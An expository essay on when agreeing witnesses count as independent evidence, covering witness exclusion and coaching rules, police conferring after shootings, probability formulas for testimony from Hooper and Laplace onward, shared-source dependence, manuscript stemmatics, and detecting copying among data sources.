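Witnesses may stay in the courtroom if they are people who are parties to the case, if their presence is essential to a party's case, or if a statute allows them to attend. A company or other organization may also designate one officer or employee to stay as its representative. These exceptions protect other interests, but each allows witnesses to fit their testimony to what they have heard. Prosecutors often designate the lead investigator, who may then testify after hearing the other witnesses. A defendant usually testifies after hearing the prosecution's witnesses,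 and in *Portuondo v. Agard* (2000) the Supreme Court allowed a prosecutor to point this out to the jury, even though an honest defendant who exercises the right to attend the trial cannot avoid the same suspicion.

Courts disagreed for decades about what an excluded witness could do outside the courtroom. *Out-of-Court Separation of Witnesses* contrasts two federal appeal court decisions. In *United States v. Sepulveda* (1993), the First Circuit held that Rule 615 excluded witnesses only from the courtroom. In *United States v. Prichard* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that an order under the rule also limited what witnesses could discuss outside. Courts agreed that a judge could expressly forbid such discussions. One court found it improper for a detective to telephone a prosecution witness every day and tell her what earlier witnesses had said.

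The narrow reading serves the aim in *State v. Silver* only if nobody tells waiting witnesses what happened in court. As Capra and Richter note, technology has given witnesses many more ways to find out. The broad reading does more to prevent tailoring, but it may be unfair to punish a witness for breaking a prohibition the judge never stated.

The amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 settled the disagreement. Crushendo's study guide *FRE 615 Excluding Witnesses* explains that an exclusion order now only keeps witnesses out of the courtroom, unless the judge adds to it. The amended text, in the Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), allows the judge to forbid people to tell excluded witnesses about the trial testimony and to forbid the witnesses to seek it out. The amendment also makes clear that an organization can keep only one representative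 in the room at a time.

Lawyers are the difficult case because they hear the testimony and also prepare the next witness. The advisory committee left judges to decide whether to restrict them, since restricting them might interfere with a defendant's right to effective counsel. The new orders also cover only what witnesses say at the trial, so if Marta and Idris have already spent six months discussing the dinner, keeping Idris out of the courtroom will not make his account independent of hers.

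### Coaching before the trial

English law forbids lawyers to rehearse testimony with their witnesses, while American law allows it provided the lawyers do not encourage anything false. The leading English case, the Court of Appeal's *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), arose from a riot and fire at the Yarl's Wood immigration detention centre in 2002. Much of the prosecution's evidence came from detention officers employed by Group 4. Group 4's solicitors had arranged training for some of these officers, using a case study very close to the real events.

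The officers' accounts differed. Several placed Henry Momodou, whom they knew, behind a security door when its window broke. One reported seeing him punch the window with his fist, another thought a piece of metal he had been holding had broken it, and a third thought it was a chair leg. A fourth blamed a different detainee. These discrepancies suggest that nobody had scripted the officers' accounts of that moment, but they do not show that the officers' evidence on other points was independent.

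The court held that witnesses should give their own evidence, influenced as little as practicable by what anyone else has said. It reasoned that an honest witness who senses that his memory differs slightly from the others' may change his emphasis, and that a dishonest one will work out how to improve his story. Training several witnesses together, it said, greatly increases both dangers. The court nevertheless upheld the convictions on this point, because the trial judge had told the jury about the training and criticized it severely.

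Lawyers may still familiarize witnesses with how a trial works. This can include a mock cross-examination if it is unrelated to the facts of the case, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026). Familiarization appears to make testimony more accurate. In Wheatcroft and Ellison's *Evidence in Court* (2012), a practising barrister cross-examined 60 people who had watched a staged crime. The half who had first read a booklet about cross-examination gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the rest. The booklet could not have supplied the answers, so it improved the witnesses' accuracy without giving them a common source for their testimony.

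In *R v FGD* (2026), the same court considered a rape complainant who had asked an AI system for help in preparing for court. The system produced 24 likely questions with suggested answers, and the trial judge stopped the case as unfair. The Court of Appeal agreed that witnesses must not be coached by any means, but reversed the judge's decision. The complainant had recorded a police interview long before using the AI system, apparently years before the trial, so the system could not have influenced that account. Human coaching usually happens in private, but the AI system had left a full record of its suggestions. Jurors could compare these with the complainant's answers in cross-examination and see which answers might have come from the system.

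### Police officers after a shooting

Police officers who witness a shooting may spend hours together before anyone takes a statement. In 2005 London officers killed Jean Charles de Menezes on an underground train after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Officers who had written up their notes together reported a shouted warning of "armed police". Passengers did not remember hearing one, and the inquest jury found that one of the two officers who fired had not given it. The officers' accounts could have agreed because of what they heard on the train or because they wrote their notes together.

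After the police shooting of Mark Duggan in 2011, the police watchdog for England and Wales, then called the IPCC, proposed separating officers as soon as it was safe. It argued that this treated them as witnesses, not suspects. Police chiefs disagreed and, in the NPCC's *Separating officers following a firearm incident*, proposed keeping a unit together under supervision, with the watchdog observing. They worried that separated officers would feel under suspicion, and that isolation after a traumatic event would harm them. The Bedfordshire Police Federation's *IPCC proposes officer separation* quotes a Court of Appeal judge who called separation "an exceptional measure" and considered supervision a reasonable safeguard.

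The dispute has left two sets of guidance with different emphases. The IOPC's *Statutory guidance to the police force on achieving best evidence*, issued in 2019 by the watchdog's successor, makes separation the preferred option until officers have given their first accounts. Forces that keep officers together must record why and take other precautions, such as filming the journey from the scene. The College of Policing's *Post-deployment*, updated in March 2026, does not require routine separation. A commander considers, in order, whether separation is safe, necessary and practical. It is unlikely to be necessary if supervision is adequate and nobody has reason to suspect an offence, misconduct or improper conferring.

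Both bodies tell officers not to confer before giving their accounts, except where safety requires it. Officers who do confer must record what they discussed and why, so that an investigator can see which points in their accounts may share a source. The IOPC also bans conferring after the first accounts, and in its guidance (IOPC, 2026) it reminds key police witnesses that they need a sound reason to depart from the ban. It also argues that separation helps honest officers, because a jury may doubt a true account if the officers conferred at length. Supervision can give the same protection, but only if it begins before the officers have had a chance to talk unobserved.

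A recording can also be a common source. Under the IOPC's guidance, officers must write their first accounts before they watch body-worn video, because footage may change their memory even of things the camera missed. The College of Policing likewise says that officers who are to watch the count of ammunition left in police weapons should, where practicable, give their own accounts first. An officer who has seen that three rounds are missing will probably remember three shots, and his memory will then not be independent evidence of how many were fired.

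## The probability of agreeing witnesses, from 1699 to the present

In 1699 the Royal Society of London published an anonymous essay that tried to calculate how much a second witness adds to the first. Its author was George Hooper, later Bishop of Bath and Wells. The subject mattered to the Church because Christianity rests on old reports of events that nobody can now check. Edmund Gibson, the clergyman who submitted the essay for a friend, complained in *Letter 0601* that a recent article in the society's journal had helped "Deists and Atheists".

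### The first formula and its mistake

In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, Hooper measured a witness's credibility by how much a listener would pay to insure against the report being false. Suppose a messenger reports that a man has gained £1,200, and the man would pay up to a sixth of that sum for such insurance. The messenger has then given him five-sixths of certainty. Hooper reasoned that if a second, equally credible messenger confirms the news, he supplies five-sixths of the missing sixth. That leaves 1/36 missing, so two messengers give 35/36 of certainty, and three give 215/216. For two witnesses with credibilities *p* and *p′*, the combined credibility is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*).

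Counting cases shows the mistake. Suppose two witnesses answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right five times in six. In 36 typical cases, both are right in 25, both are wrong in one, and one is right and the other wrong in ten. Hooper's 35 cases include the ten in which the witnesses contradict each other, which are impossible once they have agreed. That leaves 25 cases in which both are right and one in which both are wrong, so the probability that they are right is 25/26.

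For good witnesses the error is small (97 per cent where the correct figure is 96), but for poor ones it is large. If ten witnesses are each right half the time, their agreement on a yes-or-no question still leaves only an even chance that they are right, yet Hooper's formula gives 1023/1024. He used that figure to defend oral tradition, arguing that a story might have only an even chance of being true after passing through twelve people, but that ten separate chains of this kind would raise the odds to more than a thousand to one.

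Jacob Bernoulli made the same mistake in a more general theory of arguments, published in 1713. Prevost and Lhuilier, in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797), explain how Johann Heinrich Lambert exposed it. Lambert supposed that one argument proved the opposite conclusion with certainty. The probability of the original conclusion should then be zero, but Bernoulli's formula still gave a positive number. Bernoulli had counted combinations in which one argument was right and another wrong, although arguments for the same conclusion must be right or wrong together.

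Lambert also allowed for witnesses who speak carelessly, so that what they say proves nothing either way. If a witness is sometimes careless but never asserts anything false, Lambert's formula becomes the same as Hooper's. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, derive Lambert's result from Dempster–Shafer theory, a modern method that lets evidence leave some belief uncommitted. This special case does not justify Hooper's use of his formula, because he described half of certainty as an even bet on whether a report was true, and so allowed that it might be false.

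### The rule for two agreeing witnesses

Prevost and Lhuilier derive the correct rule by asking what could have caused the agreement. On a yes-or-no question there are two possible causes. Either both witnesses are right, which has probability *pp′*, or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*). The probability that they are right is the first as a share of the total:

*pp′* / (*pp′* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*))

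The rule is simpler when stated in odds, because the witnesses' odds multiply. Two agreeing witnesses at 5 to 1 each give combined odds of 25 to 1, and three give 125 to 1. Equally credible witnesses on opposite sides cancel out, so seven against four count the same as three who agree.

This rule leaves out how probable the event was to begin with. Laplace warned in 1820, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his treatise on probability, that the rule holds only if the event was as likely to have happened as not. For other events, Bayes' rule requires multiplying by the initial odds as well. If those odds were 1 to 99, two witnesses at 5 to 1 raise them to 25 to 99, or about one chance in five.

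### Laplace's urns

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace used urns to show that the value of testimony also depends on what else the witnesses might have said. Suppose an urn holds a thousand numbered tickets, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn. The chance of drawing that number was one in a thousand, but the witness is still right with probability 9/10, because a liar could have named any of the 999 numbers not drawn and would seldom have picked 79.

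Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces white. When he lies about a black ball, he can only say "white". Black balls come out 999 times in a thousand, so nearly all his announcements of "white" are lies, and the probability that the ball was white is below one in a hundred. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, draws the same distinction. Reporting an improbable outcome may damage a witness's credibility, but not if the outcome was improbable only because it was specific, like the winning number in a fair lottery.

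When two witnesses name the same ticket out of *n*, they can both be lying only if they also chose the same false number. If each liar picks at random, the chance of that is 1/(*n* − 1), and the rule becomes:

*pp′* / (*pp′* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *p′*)/(*n* − 1))

When there are only two tickets, this becomes the rule for yes-or-no questions. Suppose two witnesses are each right half the time. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is still 50 per cent. If they name the same table out of the restaurant's five, it is 80 per cent, and if they name the same ticket out of a thousand, it is 99.9 per cent. An investigator should therefore ask Marta and Idris which table they had rather than whether they sat by the window.

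Laplace saw that this advantage shrinks if the liars can hear each other. If the second liar repeats the first one's number, the division by *n* − 1 disappears and the 99.9 per cent falls back to 50. He also admitted that honest mistakes may cluster on tickets that look like the true one, and that liars may have a reason to prefer a particular ticket. He thought it would be very difficult to put all this into a formula.

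His method also covers contradictions. If the two half-reliable witnesses name different tables out of the five, each has a 36 per cent chance of being right, and there is a 27 per cent chance that both are wrong. An investigator who asks only which of them to believe overlooks this last possibility.

Two statements can also be plausible separately but hard to believe together. In another of Laplace's examples, one urn holds only white balls and the other only black, say a hundred of each. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the urn that received it. One witness says the first ball was white, and another says the second ball was white. If both are right, the white ball was put among a hundred black ones and then drawn out again. If each witness is right nine times in ten, the probability that both are right in this case is about 4 per cent.

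### What a single credibility number leaves out

Prevost and Lhuilier doubted that judges could use the theory. A judge can hardly ever determine how truthful a witness is. Ordinary testimony also contains many claims about time, place and circumstance, and the same witness may be more reliable about some than about others. McGrew and McGrew (2012) write in *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous* that many late nineteenth-century thinkers, such as the logician John Venn, gave up on calculating the probability of testimony because a formula with one reliability number per witness could not represent the details that matter in a particular case.

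The objection to using a single number for a witness's truthfulness is right. Suppose Marta tells the truth in 95 per cent of her statements but would do almost anything to protect Idris. She would say that he was at the restaurant with probability 0.98 if he was there and 0.7 if he was not. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, so judging it by her general truthfulness would badly overstate its value. She would deserve much more belief if she said that he had left early, which hurts them both.

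Modern treatments therefore give each statement its own likelihood ratio, which can change from one question to the next. An investigator still has to estimate that ratio, often from very little information, so the calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for reaching a verdict.

### Independent of what?

Multiplying likelihood ratios requires a particular kind of independence. In *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) point out that two testimonies can be independent without being more trustworthy than one. Suppose each of two witnesses accuses a suspect half the time, and neither accusation makes the other more or less likely. The suspect is guilty with probability 0.8 if exactly one of them accuses him, 0.5 if both do and 0.1 if neither does. One accusation then raises the probability of guilt from 0.55 to 0.65, but the second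 lowers it to 0.5.

Good witnesses would not normally behave like this. Both are reacting to the same crime, so an accusation from one makes an accusation from the other more likely. They are independent in the sense that matters if the crime is their only link, as was already required of Marta's and Idris's accounts. Philosophers then say that the crime "screens off" one testimony from the other. Under this condition, two incriminating testimonies raise the probability of guilt more than either could alone.

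Screening off is sufficient for this result, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg show, but not necessary. By Bayes' rule, the second report adds support whenever, given the first, it is more probable if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent. Reports from two witnesses who have discussed part of what they saw can meet this condition, although their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had never spoken.

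### Witnesses of unknown reliability

Investigators often have to judge a witness and a story at the same time. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their simplest model, a reliable witness always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, each witness has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses toss a fair coin. The probabilities change as follows as each independent witness confirms the claim.

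| Witnesses who confirm the claim | Probability that it is true | Probability that the first witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 38% |
| 2 | 79% | 53% |
| 3 | 92% | 61% |

When a witness reports something unlikely, the claim becomes more probable but the witness becomes less credible. McGrew describes a second witness's agreement as "giving back" the credibility that the first had lost.

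In the same model, two readings from one unreliable instrument can be stronger evidence than one reading from each of two. Suppose an old fire sensor has only a 10 per cent chance of working, and a broken one goes off at random in a fifth of tests. Alarms from two such sensors are 2.4 times as likely if there is a fire as if there isn't. For two alarms from the same sensor, the ratio is 3.8, because the second alarm is evidence that the sensor works. With more trustworthy sensors, two different ones are usually better. The result assumes that a broken sensor gives a fresh random answer each time. If it sticks on "alarm", the second reading adds no evidence.

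### Can agreement alone support a story?

Philosophers have argued about whether agreement can support a story that no single witness makes more probable. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour held that enough agreement between independent witnesses can support what they say, even if each report is initially more likely to be false than true. Laplace's formula shows when he is right. Suppose four witnesses each name one ticket out of a thousand, and each is right only one time in a hundred. If all four name the same ticket, the probability that it was drawn is 91 per cent.

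These witnesses are usually wrong, but they are ten times better than someone guessing. Agreement between guessers is no evidence, as in the earlier five-table example. Erik Olsson made the general point in *Against Coherence* (2005): if the reports are independent of one another given whether the claim is true or false, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1, their joint likelihood ratio is also 1.

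A reply by Duddy depends on the incidental details of testimony, and the restaurant example shows why these matter. Suppose Marta and Idris would both claim to have eaten there whether or not they did. Marta's statement that they had table four doesn't support the alibi by itself, because she could also name a table if the dinner were invented. The same is true of Idris's account. But if their answers match on the table, the waiter and the dish, the match favours the alibi by 64 to 1.

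Olsson's result still holds, because this case does not meet one of its conditions. Even if we know that the pair ate at the restaurant, their accounts are not independent, since Marta's answer about the table still helps us predict Idris's. They become independent only when we also know which table it was. The agreement is valuable because a real dinner would link the two accounts in a way that separate inventions would not.

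In *Seeing Things* (2014), Robert Hudson criticizes a similar argument in science, that a result is probably right because several independent methods converge on it. He argues that scientists usually settle such questions by establishing that one method is reliable, and that agreement from weaker methods adds little. That is good advice when there is a reliable method. An investigator who has checked the clock in the boatyard's gate hardly needs three neighbours' guesses about the time. But if nobody has checked the clock, or it has burned, the neighbours' agreement may be the best evidence available.

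### When several reports may have one source

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes several ways two doctors' diagnoses might depend on each other. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had the same training. Each link has a different effect, although all can produce the same agreement.

In another of their examples, two friends predict a storm. Each has read a weather forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, and each passes it on correctly 80 per cent of the time. The first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50 to 68 per cent. The second friend's matching prediction raises it to 82 per cent if they read different forecasts, but only to 76 per cent if they read the same one. Agreement still helps when they read the same forecast because it makes it more likely that the first friend repeated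 it correctly. However many friends read that forecast, they cannot raise the probability above 80 per cent.

An investigator may not know whether witnesses share a source. Suppose the odds that an explosion preceded the boatyard fire are 1 to 9. A neighbour will report an explosion with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it did not, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent reports have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds rise to 64 to 9, which makes the explosion 88 per cent probable.

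Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the neighbours are repeating what one of them said. If they are, their three reports provide no more evidence than one. If the explosion happened, the probability that all three report it is 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 0.54. If it did not, the probability is 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.027. The likelihood ratio falls from 64 to about 20.

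| Neighbours, all reporting an explosion | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of one source | Probability of an explosion in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 | 11.7 | 57% |
| 3 | 64 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 4 | 256 | 20.9 | 70% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18.5 | 67% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 8.8 | 50% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 4.5 | 33% |

After the fourth neighbour, each further report makes the explosion less probable. Each neighbour would miss a real explosion one time in five, so ten independent neighbours would all report it only about 11 times in 100, whereas ten people repeating one story would always agree. By the tenth report, the probability that the neighbours share a source has risen from 10 per cent to about 73 per cent.

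The fall in the likelihood ratio depends on how often honest witnesses miss things. If every neighbour were certain to notice a real explosion, unanimity would be no surprise, and the ratio would level off near 50 instead of falling. The model also assumes that people who repeat a story never change it. Under that assumption, if nine neighbours report an explosion and one denies it, they cannot all be repeating the same source, and the ratio rises to 65,536. One dissenter should count for less in a real investigation, because people often garble what they repeat.

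When four neighbours agree, looking for a fifth adds little, and asking the four how they know is much more useful. If their answers reduce the chance of a common source from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio rises from 21 to about 115.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. They took their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses identified the culprit 52 per cent of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80 per cent of witnesses still picked someone. If these witnesses picked at random from six people, an innocent suspect would be chosen about 13 per cent of the time.

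They then supposed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt is 50 per cent beforehand, three unanimous identifications raise it to a maximum of about 94 per cent, and by ten it has fallen to about 59 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

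Confidence falls further here than in the boatyard example, because identifications from a badly biased line-up provide no evidence about guilt, whereas a single neighbour's account still provides some evidence about the explosion. Gunn and colleagues treat every line-up as either fair or hopelessly biased, but real bias comes in degrees. If witnesses at a biased line-up were still a little more likely to choose a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would first fall and then rise again as more of them agreed.

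In the same paper, Gunn and colleagues use statistics to defend a Talmudic rule that required a court to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to condemn. With 23 judges, unanimity might suggest that something had gone wrong with the trial. The Talmud's own reason is that sentencing must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence. The calculation treats the judges' votes as independent, although Gunn and colleagues concede that judges talk to each other.

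Repeating a test on one computer has the same problem. Cryptographers check large prime numbers with a test that wrongly passes a composite number at most one time in four. If the runs are independent, a composite number should pass 64 in a row with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a memory fault could change the program so that it passes every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of such a fault at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times as high. Error-correcting memory can reduce that risk, but further runs cannot, because the fault affects all of them.

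### The effective number of sources

If witnesses give numbers, such as the time a fire started, an investigator can average their estimates. The effective number of sources is the number of independent witnesses whose average would be equally precise.

Suppose there are *n* estimates and their errors all have the same variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. Suppose also that the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors has *n* terms of σ², one for each witness, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

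σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For *m* independent witnesses, the variance of the average is σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten witnesses whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. A hundred are worth 3.3, which is close to the upper limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, ten witnesses are worth 5.3 and the limit is ten. So when the correlation is low, reducing it further can help more than adding many more witnesses.

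The formula assumes that all the witnesses are equally precise and equally correlated, and that the investigator takes a plain average. It also assumes that their errors average zero. If everyone in the town tends to guess ten minutes late, the average will be late too, and the investigator can't detect this from the effective number.

It can be badly misleading for yes-or-no reports. In the boatyard example, a 10 per cent chance of one common source gives the neighbours' errors a correlation of exactly 0.1. The effective number of ten neighbours is therefore 5.3, and an investigator might conclude that their unanimous reports have a likelihood ratio of 4 to the power of 5.3, or about 1,500. The true ratio is 8.8. The correlation is the same whether witnesses always influence each other a little or occasionally all repeat one person, but unanimity is far weaker evidence in the second case.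 (Later sections use correlations to compare AI models, where the same caution applies.)

### How well people allow for dependence

People do notice some kinds of dependence. In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) ran two online experiments with 100 people each. Participants read three economists' predictions of a stock market crash, which most thought unlikely, and three biologists' predictions that Norway's salmon population would grow, which most thought likely. After the first economist predicted a crash, participants trusted him less but thought a crash more probable. When the other economists agreed with him, participants' trust in him rose again, as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts.

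The participants then learned that the three experts had gone to the same school. In the first experiment, they also learned whether the school was good. Their belief in both predictions fell if it was bad, but their belief about the salmon barely changed if it was good. In the second experiment, they learned only that the school might be good or bad, and their belief still fell. It did not fall if they learned that the experts had gone to different schools. These changes were in the right direction, but the experiments did not test whether they were the right size.

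People seem to be worse at allowing for shared evidence. Pilditch and colleagues, citing their own earlier experiments, report that ordinary people underestimate how much reports overlap when they rest on the same evidence.

A more recent experiment examined separately whether people know that independence matters and whether they use that knowledge. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), recruited 480 people to play an insurance investigator looking into a warehouse fire. An expert called Eric blamed arson after examining an oily rag. Participants then chose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not, or said that the two would be equally useful.

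Most participants asked for Jimmy, the independent witness, especially if all three experts worked for the same company and examined the same evidence. This preference disappeared if Robert and Jimmy both came from other companies and had examined different evidence from Eric. But when participants read the reports, Jimmy's agreement with Eric persuaded them no more than Robert's did.

The design may have caused part of this result, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to judge Jimmy's as if they had not seen Robert's. The case for preferring Jimmy is also weaker when the experts disagree. If Robert has read Eric's report and still rejects it, he may know where Eric went wrong, while Jimmy may have missed the rag.

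## How shared mistakes reveal a common source

An investigator who suspects that several witnesses share a source can ask them where they got their information. Editors of ancient texts can't do this, because the scribes died centuries ago and seldom named the manuscripts they copied from. In the nineteenth century, editors learned to use the scribes' mistakes to work out who had copied whom.

Correct accounts agree because they describe the same event, but independent mistakes usually differ. If two newspapers spell the boatyard owner's name correctly, each may have asked the owner. If both misspell it in the same odd way, probably one copied the other or both copied a third source.

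### Families of manuscripts

The editors' method is named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German scholar who edited the New Testament and the Roman poet Lucretius. Sebastiano Timpanaro showed in *The Genesis of Lachmann's Method* (1963) that other scholars had worked out much of it.

An editor notes where the surviving copies of a text differ and decides which readings are mistakes. Copies that share mistakes are grouped into a family, assuming that they descend from a lost copy that contained those mistakes. The editor then looks for mistakes that link whole families, and draws a family tree that leads back towards the original.

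Suppose that ten manuscripts of a chronicle survive. In seven, a king's army has three hundred men, and in the other three it has three thousand. The seven also omit the same sentence and garble several of the same place names, so the editor traces them to one lost copy. Two of the other three share a different set of mistakes, and the last shares no mistakes with the others. The ten manuscripts therefore form three branches. Two of those branches have three thousand, so the editor prefers that number even though seven of the ten manuscripts have three hundred.

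Editors can't use correct readings to sort manuscripts this way, because every careful scribe preserves them. Editors also set aside any manuscript copied from another surviving one. Such a copy usually repeats all the mistakes in its source and adds some of its own.

In one ninth-century manuscript of Lucretius's poem, and in fragments of another, four passages of about fifty lines each appear at the end instead of in their proper places. A second complete manuscript has them where they belong. Two scribes are unlikely to have moved the same four passages independently. Both manuscripts probably descend from an older one in which four leaves came loose and were put at the back before it was copied. Lachmann calculated from the length of the passages that this lost manuscript had 26 lines to a page.

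If the lost manuscript from which all the others descend contained a mistake, every copy may repeat it. Comparing the copies then won't reveal the mistake, and editors can find it only if the line makes no sense or doesn't fit the metre.

Editors can also misjudge which readings are mistakes, and so draw the wrong tree. In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier pointed out that nearly all the trees his colleagues had published divided into exactly two main branches. When two branches disagree, there is no majority, so the editor can choose the reading he prefers. Bédier suspected that editors kept regrouping their manuscripts, perhaps without realizing it, until they had that freedom.

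### Mistakes that anyone might make

The main difficulty is that two scribes can make the same mistake independently. If a word occurs twice on a page, a scribe's eye may jump from the first occurrence to the second and skip the text between them. Many scribes also replaced unfamiliar words with common ones. Two manuscripts that share such mistakes may have no common source apart from the original.

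In the twentieth century, the German classicist Paul Maas set out the standard rule that an editor should group manuscripts only by shared mistakes that two scribes are very unlikely to have made independently. He called these conjunctive errors. He also described separative errors, which a later scribe could not have noticed and corrected. If one manuscript has such an error and another lacks it, the second can't be a copy of the first.

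Maas had no good way to trace the source of a text when its scribe had used two manuscripts. A scribe who copied one manuscript and corrected his copy from the other removed some of the mistakes that would have shown where his text came from. Witnesses do something similar when they compare notes and correct each other before giving their statements.

### What to establish before counting sources

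Historians adopted the editors' reasoning. It is central to Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), which the Warring States Project's *Seeing History* describes as the first comprehensive manual of the new scientific history. Langlois and Seignobos regard identical mistakes in the same places as proof that copies have a common origin, and they apply the same test to reports of events.

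Historians are advised to find out how many separate observations lie behind a set of documents before counting how many agree. Even different observers may not be independent if they belonged to the same group or one influenced the others.

Langlois and Seignobos also warn against being impressed by complete agreement. Independent observers notice different things, so their accounts usually coincide at only a few points, and those points deserve the most trust. Aquinas had argued much the same about witnesses who agree on the smallest details. The rule is sound for long narratives, in which each author chooses what to include, in what order and in what words, but it is less useful for short factual answers, which careful people may all get right.

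### How much a shared mistake is worth

Websites and databases also copy from each other, often without acknowledgement, so false reports can appear in many places at once. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines. (The airline had gone bankrupt once, in 2002, and an old article about it resurfaced in 2008 as if it were news.)

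In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned the editors' reasoning into a calculation. Suppose an independent source gets an entry wrong with probability ε and is then equally likely to give any of *n* wrong values. A copier takes each entry from the other source with probability *c* and otherwise supplies its own. The following probabilities assume that ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8.

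| The two sources have | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same right value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 to 1 for copying |
| the same wrong value | ε²/*n* = 0.004 | *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n* = 0.161 | 40 to 1 for copying |
| different values | 0.356 | (1 − *c*) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 5 to 1 against copying |

Two independent sources rarely give the same wrong value, as in Laplace's example of the numbered tickets. One shared mistake is therefore about as strong evidence of a common source as twenty shared correct entries.

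Suppose two harbour clerks each record which of eleven moorings each of twenty boats used. Their registers agree on sixteen boats and differ on four. If all sixteen matches are correct, the evidence favours independence by 34 to 1. If fourteen are correct and two are shared mistakes, it favours copying by 33 to 1. An investigator who knew only that the registers agreed on 80 per cent of the boats could not tell these cases apart.

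In this model, complete agreement is also suspicious if the clerks often make mistakes. If each clerk errs one time in five and the registers match on all twenty boats, with every entry right, the odds favour copying by 38 to 1, because clerks working independently should have disagreed somewhere. If each errs only one time in a hundred, the odds are about 1.2 to 1.

The calculation works for any shared value if we know how likely an independent source is to give it. Call that probability *q*. Two independent sources both give the value with probability *q*². If one is a copier, they both give it with probability *cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*². Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio for copying:

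(1 − *c*) + *c*/*q*

This puts numbers on Maas's distinction. Suppose that six in ten clerks who make a mistake write down the same obvious wrong mooring, perhaps the one next to the right one, and that the rest are spread evenly over the other nine wrong moorings. Sharing the obvious mistake then favours copying by only 7 to 1, while sharing one of the others favours it by 90 to 1. A shared answer is stronger evidence of copying when independent sources would rarely give it, so a correct but obscure detail can also be evidence of copying.

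Publishers sometimes plant false entries to catch copiers. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case in the US Supreme Court, 1,309 listings in one telephone directory were identical to those in another. Most of these matches proved little, because both publishers were listing the same people. But four of the listings were fictitious, and the first publisher had inserted them to detect copying. Nobody could have found those four people independently. (The copier still won, because the court held that copyright does not protect bare facts.)

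### Estimating copying and truth together

Using shared mistakes to detect copying requires knowing which values are wrong. A vote among the sources gives the wrong answer if many of them copied the same mistake. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copied and which values are true, using each estimate to improve the other.

In one illustration, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, the fourth is an exact copy of the third, and the fifth is a copy with one extra mistake. A simple vote produces the same three errors as the copied list.

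The algorithm first estimates how likely it is that one source in each pair copied the other, without assuming that any value is right. The first two sources share three values, which gives a copying probability of 0.87. Each pair among the last three shares four or five values, which gives 0.99.

It then counts votes for each value, but gives a source that may have copied only part of a vote. If three sources almost certainly copied from each other (a probability of 0.99), the first gets a full vote. Since a copier copies 80 per cent of its entries, the second gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.21 of a vote, and the third gets 0.21², or about 0.04. Together the three have about 1.25 votes instead of three.

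The algorithm provisionally treats the winning values as true and estimates the copying again. The first two sources now appear to share only correct values, so the probability of copying between them falls to 0.18. The last three share two or three mistakes, so the probability of copying among them stays high. The algorithm repeats these steps until the winning values stop changing. The votes for two of the scientists changed as follows.

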